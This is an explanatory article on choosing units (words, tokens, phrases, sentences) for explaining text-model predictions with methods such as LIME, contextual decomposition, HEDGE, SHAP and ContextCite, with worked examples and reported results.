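An analyst who chooses words still has to decide how to treat a word that appears more than once. By default, LIME removes every occurrence of a word together and gives them one score, so its unit is the distinct word rather than each occurrence.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the default version creates its perturbations:

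1. It lists the *d* distinct words in the text.
2. It picks a number *s* from 1 to *d*, with equal probability.
3. It picks *s* of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each.
4. It runs the model on what is left, and repeats the process, 5,000 times by default.

LIME then fits its linear surrogate, giving each perturbation the weight

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

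The weight falls as LIME deletes a larger share of the distinct words. The bandwidth *ν*, 0.25 by default, controls how fast it falls. LIME counts each deleted word once, however many times it appears in the text.

Consider a review that contains the sentence "The acting is good, but good luck following the plot." The first "good" is praise and the second is part of a complaint. Suppose a model gives these probabilities that the review is positive, and that no other word matters:

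| First "good" | Second "good" | Probability of a positive review | Does LIME try this version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.6 | Yes |
| Absent | Present | 0.3 | No |
| Present | Absent | 0.8 | No |
| Absent | Absent | 0.5 | Yes |

The first "good" raises the probability by 0.3 and the second lowers it by 0.2. LIME compares only the first row with the last, so it gives "good" a score of 0.1. If the two effects were equal in size, the score would be zero, the same as for a word with no effect. More samples would not help, because LIME never produces a text with only one "good".

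Mardaoui and Garreau's main result describes the scores that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. When the bandwidth is large and the text has many distinct words, the score of word *j* is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid w_j \text{ present}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j}\mathbb{E}[f \mid w_k \text{ present}]\right)$$

Here *f* is the model's output. The formula compares the average output when the word is present with the typical average when some other word is present. The paper doesn't specify the constant, but it works out to 3 under LIME's sampling scheme.

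In the example, the average output is 0.6 when "good" is present. If we only know that some other word is present, there is about a two-thirds chance that "good" is too. The chance is above one half because a perturbation that kept one word probably removed fewer words overall. The average output is then 0.5 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.567. This is 0.033 less than 0.6, and multiplying the difference by 3 gives 0.1, as expected.

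The theory shows that LIME behaves sensibly in simple cases. If a model outputs 1 when a particular word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and all others 0. Scores are also additive, so the explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations.

The choice of bandwidth, *ν*, can change the sign of a word's score, though. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative score when *ν* was about 0.1 and a positive one when it was above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose *ν*. Their guarantee also becomes weak for long texts, because the number of samples it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. This bound probably overstates the number needed, since the default 5,000 samples gave scores close to the theoretical ones for a review with 35 distinct words.

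Removing all occurrences of a word together makes sense for a model that only counts words, the kind Mardaoui and Garreau analysed, because the two uses of "good" are interchangeable in such a model. A language model also uses word order, so they can have different effects.

LIME's `bow=False` setting makes each occurrence of a word a separate unit. ferret, a toolkit for explaining text models, uses this setting but gives LIME token IDs instead of words, so its units are tokens at particular positions. Two sets of results can both be labelled LIME but contain scores for different units, so researchers should report which setting they used.

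Treating occurrences of a word separately can also cause problems. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, compared LIME with Anchors, a later method that treats them separately. Anchors looks for a short list of words that keeps the model's prediction the same at least 95 per cent of the time when it replaces each of the other words with probability one half.

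They applied both methods to a simple model that calls a review positive if it contains "very" and "good". Anchors included "very" in its explanation of a review that contained the word four times, but left it out when they added a fifth.

The reason is Anchors' 95 per cent threshold. If Anchors keeps only "good", the prediction changes only when every "very" is replaced. With four occurrences, at least one survives 93.75 per cent of the time, just below the threshold. With five, the figure is about 96.9 per cent, so "good" is enough by itself. LIME gives "very" and "good" equal scores in both cases. Leave-one-out applied to individual places would do worse than either method. Each "very" would score zero, like Dave's job and city, because the remaining occurrences would preserve the prediction.

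### What counts as a word

Even in English, software needs a rule for where words begin and end. LIME's default rule splits the text at every character that is not a letter, a digit or an underscore, so "don't" becomes "don" and "t". Compounds make the choice look more arbitrary. "Health insurance" is two words in English, but its German equivalent, "Krankenversicherung", is one, so a word-level method gives the same concept two scores in English and one in German.

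In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, LIME's default rule would treat everything between two punctuation marks as one word, so the analyst needs a program that splits the text into words. Different programs can split the same text differently, which changes the scores.

It is also less clear how models assemble words in Chinese. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examined a model's early layers before and after fine-tuning (further training). After fine-tuning, the model assembled words better in Arabic and German but fragmented them more in Chinese. The paper suggests that the model relies more on memorisation for Chinese. Findings about English words may therefore not apply to every language.

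Tokens can be even less useful outside English. Mehta and colleagues compared how many tokens the tokenizer of Qwen3, a 2025 model, needs for the same content in 111 languages. Hindi takes more than four times as many tokens as English, and Odia, a language of eastern India, takes about ten times as many, even though the texts have similar numbers of characters. When a tokenizer has no entry for a character, it can fall back on the bytes that encode it. A Chinese character takes three bytes, so a token may be only a third of a character, which no reader could interpret.

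Arabic script is another reason to prefer words, because its letters change shape depending on their neighbours. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, note that a fragment of a word in this script has no valid form by itself. They also found that charts of whole-word scores were often unreadable in languages written from right to left.

SHAP and LIME charts commonly use Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Older versions of Matplotlib could draw letters in the wrong order and fail to join them. To measure the problem, Zia and Malik drew 200 word labels in each of four languages, read them back with text-recognition software and counted the errors. A character error rate of 0 means the software recovered the word perfectly, and a rate near 1 means it recovered almost nothing.

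| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8 | Matplotlib 3.11.0 | Reference for correctly drawn text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.147 | 0.236 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.344 | 0.374 |

The June 2026 release, version 3.11.0, largely fixed the problem. The remaining errors in Hebrew and Urdu come mostly from the recognition software, which also makes mistakes on correctly drawn text. But the new version breaks a common workaround that reorders the letters in advance, because Matplotlib now reorders them a second time. Charts made with that workaround had error rates between 0.815 and 0.981 after the upgrade, and Matplotlib shows no warning.

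This affects the case for words, which depends on people being able to read the explanation. It is not a flaw in SHAP or LIME themselves, since the attribution scores were correct throughout. Zia and Malik tested recognition by software, not by readers of these languages.

### Words in the output

The same issues arise in explaining why a model produced a particular word. If a word has several tokens, multiplying their probabilities, as for a whole response, gives a result that also includes longer words starting with the same tokens. For example, if "golfing" consists of "golf" and "ing", the probability of the token "golf" includes some cases in which the model goes on to write "golfing".

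Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, applied a correction for this to models that translate speech into text. They wanted to find which parts of a recording made a model choose a feminine word over a masculine one, or the reverse. The correction, which Pimentel and Meister proposed in 2024, is

$$p(\text{word}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i) \times \frac{p(\text{a new word starts after } t_n)}{p(\text{a new word starts at } t_1)}$$

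where *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>n</sub> are the word's tokens. The numerator is the probability that the word ends after its last token. The denominator adjusts for the probability that a new word begins at this position in the first place.

In Italian, for example, a male student is "studente" and a female student is "studentessa", which the model writes as the tokens "_studente" and "ssa". Multiplying token probabilities gives "studente" a probability of 0.908 and "studentessa" 0.899. These cannot both be right, because the words are alternatives and their probabilities add up to more than 1. Almost all of the 0.908 comes from cases where "ssa" follows. Correcting for this lowers the probability of "studente" to 0.004.

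An attribution method that used the uncorrected number would treat the masculine word as slightly more likely, although the model chose the feminine one. Conti and colleagues found fewer than ten cases in which the correction changed which word ranked higher. They also removed the highest-scoring parts of each recording and counted how often the translation switched gender. Compared with simple multiplication, the correction made no significant difference to this count in French, Spanish or Italian. The correction matters mainly when one of the compared words is the beginning of another.

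## The case for phrases

A word's effect depends on the words around it. "Bad" normally makes a film review more negative, but "not bad" is mild praise. In "the ending made it worth it", the last four words together are praise, although most of them are just as common in complaints. Scoring these words separately splits up an effect that comes from the whole phrase.

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin et al., 2019) gives the example of a negative review that contains "not interesting". Leave-one-out gives "interesting" a negative score because the review becomes less negative without it. Shapley values divide the effect of the phrase between the two words. Neither method shows that "interesting" is a favourable word and that "not" reversed it. An explanation can show this only if it has separate scores for "not", "interesting" and "not interesting".

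Most phrase-based methods also score single words. They produce a hierarchical explanation, which is a tree with single words at the bottom, phrases in the middle and the whole text at the top, and they give every group in the tree its own score.

Choosing the phrases is difficult. The 14 words of the Palm Coast prompt form 105 groups of neighbouring words, counting single words, and 16,383 groups if the words need not be neighbours. Scoring every group would produce too many scores to read. Researchers can instead choose phrases by grammar or by testing which words the model combines.

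### Multiword expressions

The argument is simplest for multiword expressions, combinations of words with a meaning of their own. They include names such as "Palm Coast", idioms such as "spilled the beans" and phrasal verbs such as "give up". If an analyst replaces "beans" with "rice", the phrase describes spilled food instead of a revealed secret. The score for "beans" then reflects that change in meaning, which doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model mentioned a secret. Replacing the whole idiom gives a more useful comparison.

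The attention head in GPT-2 that links the pieces of words also links "Jackson" to "Peter", which gives this argument some support. Busigin and Pinter found a weak effect between neighbouring words, but they tested ordinary phrases such as "the cat", whose meaning follows from their parts. Repeating their experiment with names and idioms would better test whether models assemble multiword expressions as they assemble words.

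Some expressions are also hard to mark as a single stretch of text. In "she gave the job up", "the job" separates the two parts of the phrasal verb "gave up". A method that groups only adjacent words has to either include "the job" in the unit or split the verb.

### Splitting the hidden state

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, a way to score any phrase in a text that an LSTM has read. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one word at a time. It keeps a hidden state, a vector that summarises the text so far, and makes its prediction from the final one. Contextual decomposition splits the hidden state after each word *t* into two parts:

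$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Here *β*<sub>t</sub> is the contribution of the phrase alone, and *γ*<sub>t</sub> is everything that involves other words. The method works as follows:

1. Both parts start at zero.
2. When the network reads a word in the phrase, the word's input goes to the phrase's part. The input of any other word goes to the rest.
3. The network applies curved functions, such as tanh, to sums of several terms. The method divides the result among the terms by averaging over the orders in which they could be added, as a Shapley value does.
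4. The network also multiplies vectors. The method expands each product and credits the phrase only with terms that involve no other words.
5. After the last word, the method applies the network's output weights to the phrase's part. The result is the phrase's score.

The fourth step separates a phrase's own effect from the effect other words have on it. In "used to be my favorite", the opening words turn praise into a complaint. When the analyst scores "my favorite", the method assigns this reversal to *γ*, so the phrase can keep a positive score. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, "my favorite" scored strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative. Older methods, including leave-one-out and integrated gradients, scored "favorite" as neutral or negative.

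For a broader test, Murdoch and colleagues used film reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of each phrase as well as the whole review. They selected phrases that made up between one third and two thirds of a review and whose sentiment was opposite to the review's. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, against 0.61 for gradient × input, 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.33 for integrated gradients.

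The two gradient methods were at a disadvantage because their phrase scores were sums of word scores. Leave-one-out removed the whole phrase and still did worse, so direct scoring doesn't explain the entire gap. The test also assumes that the LSTM interprets phrases as people do. If the network misinterpreted a phrase, a correct explanation would differ from the human rating and score lower.

The method can also measure what a negation adds. Murdoch and colleagues took the score of a phrase such as "isn't a bad film" and subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negates. The remainder clearly separated negations that turned criticism into praise from those that did the reverse. With leave-one-out, the scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

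*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that contextual decomposition can only approximate the effect of a phrase, because words interact in nonlinear ways. Dividing credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words adds further error.

### Building phrases from words

Contextual decomposition scores a phrase but does not choose one. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, added a search and called the result agglomerative contextual decomposition, or ACD. They also extended the scoring rules to other kinds of network. For text, the search has four steps:

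1. Score every word with contextual decomposition.
2. Move the highest-scoring groups into the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word, and rank the extensions by how much the extra word adds to the score.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the tree contains every word.

In the paper's example, "not very good", the method first joins "very" to "good", which makes a strongly positive phrase, and then adds "not", which makes the whole phrase negative.

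In one case, an LSTM wrongly classified a negative film review as positive. The tree showed that the network had sensibly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a later phrase, about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. The error appeared only where the two phrases joined, so word scores could not have located it.

Singh and colleagues tested whether such trees help people. They showed eleven graduate students explanations from two models, one damaged by shuffling a quarter of its weights, and asked which model was more accurate. For film reviews, the students did better than chance only with ACD or plain contextual decomposition. ACD was significantly better than integrated gradients and removing text, but not significantly better than contextual decomposition. The study is therefore better evidence for phrase-aware scores than for the tree. The students also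 said they trusted the model's predictions most with ACD, but this does not show that their trust was justified.

### Separating a phrase from its neighbours

Jin and colleagues objected that both methods' scores for a phrase still depend on the words around it. The natural way to measure the effect of combining two phrases is to subtract their separate scores from their joint score. This gives the wrong answer if each separate score already includes some influence from the other phrase.

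The problem comes from the third step of contextual decomposition. Suppose the phrase contributes 1 to a sum and the network applies tanh to the total. If the other words contribute 0, the phrase gets tanh(1), or about 0.76. If they contribute 3, the phrase gets the average of tanh(1) and tanh(4) − tanh(3), or about 0.38. The other words have halved the phrase's credit without changing its contribution to the sum.

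Their remedy, called sampling and occlusion (SOC), varies the neighbours and averages over the results:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \bigl[s(r, c, p) - s(r, c, \mathbf{0})\bigr]$$

In this formula, *p* is the phrase, *c* is a set of replacement words for its neighbours, and *r* is the unchanged rest of the text. *s* is the model's score for the class, and **0** stands for padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to the same length. A language model trained on similar text proposes the replacements in 𝒞. For each *c*, the method measures how much the score falls when padding replaces the phrase.

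Some invented scores for "favorite" show the difference this makes. Higher scores are more positive:

| Neighbouring words | Score with "favorite" | Score with padding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "used to be my" (original) | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| "this is still my" (sampled) | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| "it was easily their" (sampled) | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Removing "favorite" from the original text gives the word a score of −0.4. Its average score over the two sampled contexts is 1.65, which reflects that "favorite" is normally praise. Comparing this average with the score for all of "used to be my favorite" shows how much the phrase's opening words change the score.

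Jin and colleagues tested SOC on an LSTM and on BERT, using 20 samples of the ten words nearest to each phrase. They measured the correlation between phrase scores and human sentiment ratings on film reviews:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Removing the phrase from the original text | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| ACD | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Giving the model the phrase alone | 0.56 | 0.49 |

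SOC had a clear advantage on BERT, but on the LSTM it did no better than the simplest method, which gives the model only the phrase. A version of contextual decomposition that samples the neighbouring words performed about as well as SOC on the LSTM and slightly worse on BERT. This suggests that sampling the context accounts for much of the improvement.

Making scores independent of context makes them less specific to the prediction being explained. Someone who asks why the model classified this review as negative wants to know how "favorite" affected that prediction, but SOC measures the word's effect across many contexts. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this brings their method closer to a description of the model's general behaviour. They argue that arranging the scores in a tree still makes them useful for explaining a single prediction, because the upper levels show what the words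 did in combination.

### Dividing the text from the top

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, took the opposite route to ACD. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text as one group and keeps dividing it:

1. Consider every place where the method could cut one of the current groups in two.
2. Measure the interaction between the two parts that each cut would create.
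3. Make the cut where the interaction is weakest, and score both parts.
4. Repeat until every group is a single word.

The core of the method is its measure of interaction. For two neighbouring parts *a* and *b*, and a set *S* of other groups that are present, it computes

$$\gamma(a,b,S) = v(S \cup \{a,b\}) - v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S \cup \{b\}) + v(S)$$

where *v* is the probability of the predicted class when padding replaces everything absent. If the effects of *a* and *b* simply add up, the result is zero. HEDGE then averages over the possible companions:

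$$\phi(a,b) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{a,b\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\gamma(a,b,S)$$

Here *N* contains *a*, *b* and their nearest neighbours, and *M* is the number of groups in *N*. Considering only the neighbours keeps the number of model runs manageable.

The formula keeps the sign of the interaction, so the "weakest" interaction is the most negative one, rather than the one closest to zero. In the earlier example, the model predicts golf if Dave is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. Either fact is enough, so *γ* is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A cut between these facts scores lower than a cut between two parts with no interaction, so HEDGE would separate them early. It therefore tends to keep together words that depend on each other, such as "not" and "bad", and to separate words that can substitute for each other.

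HEDGE scores a group of words by giving the model only those words. The score is the probability of the predicted class minus that of the next most likely class. Jin and colleagues had found that a similar approach, giving BERT the phrase alone, matched human ratings much less closely than SOC did.

Because HEDGE takes its groups from the model, it can reveal differences between models. One positive film review contained the words "not a bad". BERT classified the review correctly, and HEDGE separated "not a bad" from the other words at its first cut. An LSTM classified the same review as negative, and HEDGE's tree for the LSTM showed no such phrase. The LSTM had responded to "bad" and did not capture the interaction between "not" and "bad".

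Chen and colleagues also compared dividing the text from the top down with merging words from the bottom up, using the same measure of interaction. In "a waste of good performance", dividing found the phrase "waste of good", while merging connected "waste" with "good" only at the last step. They suggest that merging did worse because the bottom of the tree has more groups, which leads to larger errors in the estimates, and because early mistakes carry through to later merges.

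Their main test provides little evidence about phrases. They removed the highest-scoring fifth of the words and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. HEDGE caused the largest fall on all three kinds of network. For BERT on short film reviews, the fall was 0.479, compared with 0.464 for leave-one-out. But the removed words came from the bottom level of the tree, where every unit is a single word, so the test evaluates the scoring rule and not the grouping.

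A second test does evaluate the grouping. Chen and colleagues took the highest-scoring phrase in each review, scattered its words at random through the text and measured the fall in probability. If the phrase works as a unit, scattering it should lower the probability. For an LSTM on short reviews, the average fall was 0.020 with HEDGE's phrases and 0.015 with ACD's. For BERT with HEDGE it was 0.124, so BERT seems to depend more on phrases staying intact. But scattering the words also damages the sentence's grammar, and the test doesn't separate this effect from the loss of the phrase.

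In a third test, nine people tried to guess an LSTM's prediction from the top word or phrase of up to five words. They guessed correctly for 89 per cent of reviews with HEDGE, 85 per cent with LIME and 68 per cent with ACD. Phrases helped here, but LIME came close with single words.

### Taking the groups from grammar

Searching for interactions takes many model runs. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, can group words without running the model. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, used simple patterns of nouns and verbs to divide reviews into chunks, such as "The movie", "does n't serve up" and "lots of laughs". They scored each chunk by how much it changed a recurrent network's hidden state and how much of this change lasted to the end of the text.

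Grouping words sensibly does not guarantee a phrase score independent of the word scores. In their formula, a chunk's score is always the sum of its words' scores, because adding the scores of neighbouring words cancels the intermediate terms. The phrase score can still reflect some composition, since the network's response to each word depends on the words before it.

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses grammar differently and applies it to models that generate text. It starts from a dependency tree, in which each word hangs from the word it modifies. In "The band played old songs", the verb "played" is at the top, "band" and "songs" are below it, and "The" and "old" are at the bottom.

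Where an ordinary Shapley value uses every possible set of the other words, SyntaxShap uses only sets that fit the tree. A set that contains words from one level must contain all the words from the levels above it. The score of word *i* is the plain average

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{S} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

over the *N*<sub>i</sub> allowed sets that leave out word *i* and go no deeper than its level. For the example sentence, this greatly reduces the number of sets:

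| Words | Level in the tree | Sets used by SyntaxShap | Sets used by the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "played" | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| "band", "songs" | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| "The", "old" | 3 | 6 | 16 |

The restriction breaks the efficiency axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the difference in output between the full prompt and the empty one, so a SyntaxShap score is not a share of the output. Amara and colleagues argue that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee a good choice of features and can sometimes work against it.

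SyntaxShap is only partly a method for phrases. It uses grammar to determine which words are tested together, but it still gives each word its own score, and its sets follow levels of the tree instead of phrases. In the example, "The band" is never an allowed set, because any set that contains "The" must also contain "played", "band" and "songs".

Amara and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 and on Mistral 7B, a 2023 model. They kept the half of the words with the highest scores and measured how far the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next tokens fell. These are the results for a dataset of general factual statements, where lower is better:

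| Method | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SyntaxShap | 0.350 | 0.638 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.257 | 0.760 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.283 | 0.786 |
| Random scores | 0.572 | 0.711 |

Two other datasets gave the same rankings. SyntaxShap did best on Mistral, the newer model, and worse than the ordinary methods on the older one. But on Mistral, random scores also beat leave-one-out and Shapley values. Either those methods were misleading or the test measures something other than the quality of an explanation, so SyntaxShap's lead on Mistral is weak evidence for using grammar.

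Amara and colleagues also examined 22 sentences in which Mistral ignored a negation, for example by continuing "A father is not a" with "father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80 per cent of them. They conclude that the model reasons differently from people. The scores could also be wrong, since the model answered as one would expect if the negation had no effect.

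Parsers make mistakes, and Amara and colleagues recommend their method only for English sentences without convoluted grammar. The method also handles only one sentence at a time, so splitting a longer prompt into sentences can lose the connections between them.

A more basic objection to parsers is that they impose a linguist's grouping on a model that may not use it. This is a serious problem if the aim is to discover which words the model combines, but less serious if the aim is to compare models. In the HEDGE example, a parser would have supplied the phrase "not a bad" for both BERT and the LSTM, and scoring it in each model could then show that only BERT treated it as praise.

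### Phrases in the SHAP library

PartitionSHAP, a method in the widely used SHAP library, combines a fixed tree with Shapley values. It divides the credit for a prediction between the two main branches of the tree, then divides each branch's share between its own branches, and continues down towards the tokens. Game theorists call the results Owen values.

The library builds the tree from the text without running the model. A comment in the code, quoted in a developer's Chinese-language notes, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, describes the tree as a clustering of tokens aligned with sentence structure. The tree joins two groups at a time, so a text of *M* tokens needs *M* − 1 joins. HEDGE, which Amara and colleagues describe as the basis for PartitionSHAP, instead runs the model to decide where to cut.

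With a balanced tree, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the runs. For exact Shapley values, doubling the length squares the number of runs.

Users can also limit the number of runs, so the method may stop before it reaches individual tokens. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notes that credit often stays on the internal nodes of the tree, and that this works well for text, where crediting a continuous stretch makes sense. A phrase can thus receive a single score. But whether the reader gets scores for phrases or tokens depends partly on the limit on runs, not only on how the model uses the words.

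By default, the library replaces the tokens in a hidden phrase with the tokenizer's mask token, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none. The `collapse_mask_token` option replaces several absent tokens in a row with a single mask. For example, in "What a great movie! if you have no taste", the second part reverses the first. If the method hides the last five words, it can insert five masks, or just one with the option turned on.

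The model can infer the length of a missing phrase from five masks, but not from one. Using a single mask also shortens the text and hides the boundary between neighbouring phrases, because hiding two of them leaves one mask, just as hiding one longer phrase does. Two analyses with identical phrases can therefore test the model on different texts, so researchers should report how they placed the masks along with the tree.

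### Words that are not neighbours

The word groups in ACD and HEDGE and the chunks used by Du and colleagues contain only neighbouring words. This makes them easy to read, but related words can be far apart. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* that this restriction makes little sense for transformers, whose attention can connect any two words directly.

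They give an example from a task in which BERT decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that a buffet is "available", and the second says that a place "has a" buffet. The decision depends on connecting these words across the two sentences. A method that can only group neighbouring words cannot put them in one group without including every word in between.

Their method starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two groups with the strongest interaction, wherever they are in the text. It measures the interaction by how much removing one group changes the other's score:

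$$\phi_{ij} = \bigl|A(c_i) - A^{-c_j}(c_i)\bigr| + \bigl|A(c_j) - A^{-c_i}(c_j)\bigr|$$

Here *A*(*c*<sub>i</sub>) is the score of group *c*<sub>i</sub> under a method such as leave-one-out, and the superscript −*c*<sub>j</sub> means that group *c*<sub>j</sub> is absent.

In the golf example, this method would merge the two facts early, whereas HEDGE would separate them. "Palm Coast" has a leave-one-out score of 0 when both facts are present and 1 when "lawyer" is removed. The score for "lawyer" changes in the same way when "Palm Coast" is removed, so the interaction is 2. The merged group would get a score of 1, which correctly shows that the prediction depends on having at least one of the two facts.

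Ju and colleagues tested the method on BERT with film reviews and pairs of sentences. When they deleted or padded the highest-scoring 10 or 20 per cent of words, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 62.8 percentage points. The average drop was 56.2 for LIME, 54.7 for HEDGE, 52.5 for leave-one-out and 47.9 for ACD. The HEDGE paper had reported that LIME did very badly on BERT, so rankings like these may depend on how each group set up its comparisons.

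The best evidence against restricting phrases to neighbouring words comes from a more controlled experiment, which compared the method with a version that could merge only neighbours. The unrestricted method did better on both datasets, whatever share of the words was removed. Merging groups at random gave little or no benefit, so the improvement did not come simply from having more groups to choose from.

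Jin and colleagues found that including more distant neighbours in SOC stopped helping after a certain point, and concluded that far-apart words usually do not interact. Both findings may be right for their own tasks. Jin and colleagues' evidence came from short film reviews, where most of the relevant words are close together. A question at the end of a long prompt is more like the buffet example, because the answer often depends on a passage much earlier in the text.

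Scattered groups are harder to read, though, and finding them takes more computation. The method compares every pair of groups, so the first merge requires 91 comparisons for a 14-word prompt and 499,500 for a 1,000-word prompt. Ju and colleagues used simple scoring methods for this reason.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, tried to make this search faster. Their method maps BERT's word vectors into hyperbolic space, a curved space that can represent trees with little distortion. It learns one map from the class labels and another from dependency trees. It combines the resulting distances with leave-one-out scores and builds a tree by joining the closest words first, even if they are not adjacent in the text.

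PE was about twice as fast as SOC and six times as fast as the version of Ju and colleagues' method that uses LIME. It also did better than the other methods when the researchers removed the highest-scoring words. This was again a test of word scores, so it does not show that PE's groups are better. The method also needs access to the model's internal vectors, and it needs a parser, which searching for interactions was meant to avoid.

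### Long prompts and generated answers

Long texts are a problem even when phrases are limited to neighbouring words. With 20 samples, SOC runs the model 40 times for each phrase, once with the phrase and once without it in each sampled context. Scoring all 105 groups of neighbouring words in the Palm Coast prompt would take 4,200 runs. A 1,000-word prompt has 500,500 such groups, and scoring them all would take about 20 million runs.

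If a parser supplies a tree that always joins two groups at a time, a 1,000-word prompt has only 1,999 groups to score. Scoring them takes about 80,000 runs, which is still a lot for one explanation. An analyst can reduce the number of runs further by scoring whole sentences first and searching for phrases only in those that matter, but this can miss a phrase that depends on a distant sentence.

Most of these methods also come from research on classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. HEDGE scores a phrase by comparing the predicted class with the next most likely class. A language model writing a paragraph has no such list, because the alternatives are all the other paragraphs it could have written.

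This limits HEDGE's scoring rule more than its search. The interaction formula takes only one number for each perturbed text, which could be the log probability of a fixed answer. An analyst could use the formula to divide the text into phrases and then score each phrase by leave-one-out. SOC could use the same log probability, with a language model to propose the neighbouring words. Contextual decomposition is harder to transfer because it requires rules for splitting every operation inside the network.

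## The case for sentences and passages

A 1,000-word prompt contains half a million phrases but perhaps only 50 sentences, so an analyst can measure the effect of removing each sentence with 51 runs of the model.

A sentence is also the smallest part of a text that normally makes a claim. "Dave lives in Palm Coast" is true or false, unlike the phrase "Palm Coast". *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* chooses sentences for this reason, arguing that single tokens are ambiguous and that a sentence expresses a complete thought. This helps a reader check an answer, because they can ask whether a sentence supports it but not whether a word like "Coast" does.

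Removing a sentence also usually leaves grammatical text. Deleting "Palm" from "Palm Coast" leaves a man who lives in "Coast", but a page with one sentence missing usually reads normally. Even when the text stays grammatical, though, the removal can change what a remaining sentence means. *ContextCite* gives the example of a sentence about John, who lives in Boston, and one about Charlie, who lives in New York, followed by "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John.

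Sentences also keep the number of combinations manageable. A text of 20 sentences and 500 tokens has 2<sup>20</sup> subsets of sentences, or about a million, and 2<sup>500</sup> subsets of tokens, or about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup>. At a thousand runs per second, testing every subset of sentences would take under 18 minutes, while testing every subset of tokens would be impossible on any computer. The difference is smaller for leave-one-out, which needs 21 runs for the sentences and 501 for the tokens.

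### Fitting a surrogate to random deletions

*ContextCite* applies LIME's approach to the sentences of a context, such as a set of news articles that a model reads before it answers a question:

1. A standard tool splits the context into *d* sentences. The question stays whole.
2. The method keeps or deletes each sentence at random, with equal probability.
3. The model reads what is left, and the method records the probability *p* that it would write the original response.
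4. The method converts this probability into its logit, *y* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
5. It repeats the second, third and fourth steps *n* times, for example 32, and fits a linear surrogate to the results.

The surrogate's weights are the sentences' scores. They solve

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - b - w \cdot v_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

where *v*<sub>i</sub> is the presence vector for the *i*-th deletion pattern. The first sum penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, a technique called the lasso. The method predicts the logit because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while a straight line can take any value.

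With 98 sentences and only 32 runs, an ordinary regression would have more unknown weights than data points. The lasso can still work because most responses depend on few sentences. Each sentence is present in a different set of runs, and an irrelevant sentence's set is unlikely to match the rises and falls in the response's probability. In theory, the number of runs needed grows with *k* log *d*, where *k* is the number of sentences that matter and *d* is the total number of sentences. If *k* stays the same, going from 100 sentences to 1,000 therefore requires only about 50% more runs.

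In one example in the paper, Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. The results formed four clusters, one for each combination of two sentences being present or absent. The effect of removing both sentences was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear surrogate predicted the model's behaviour well.

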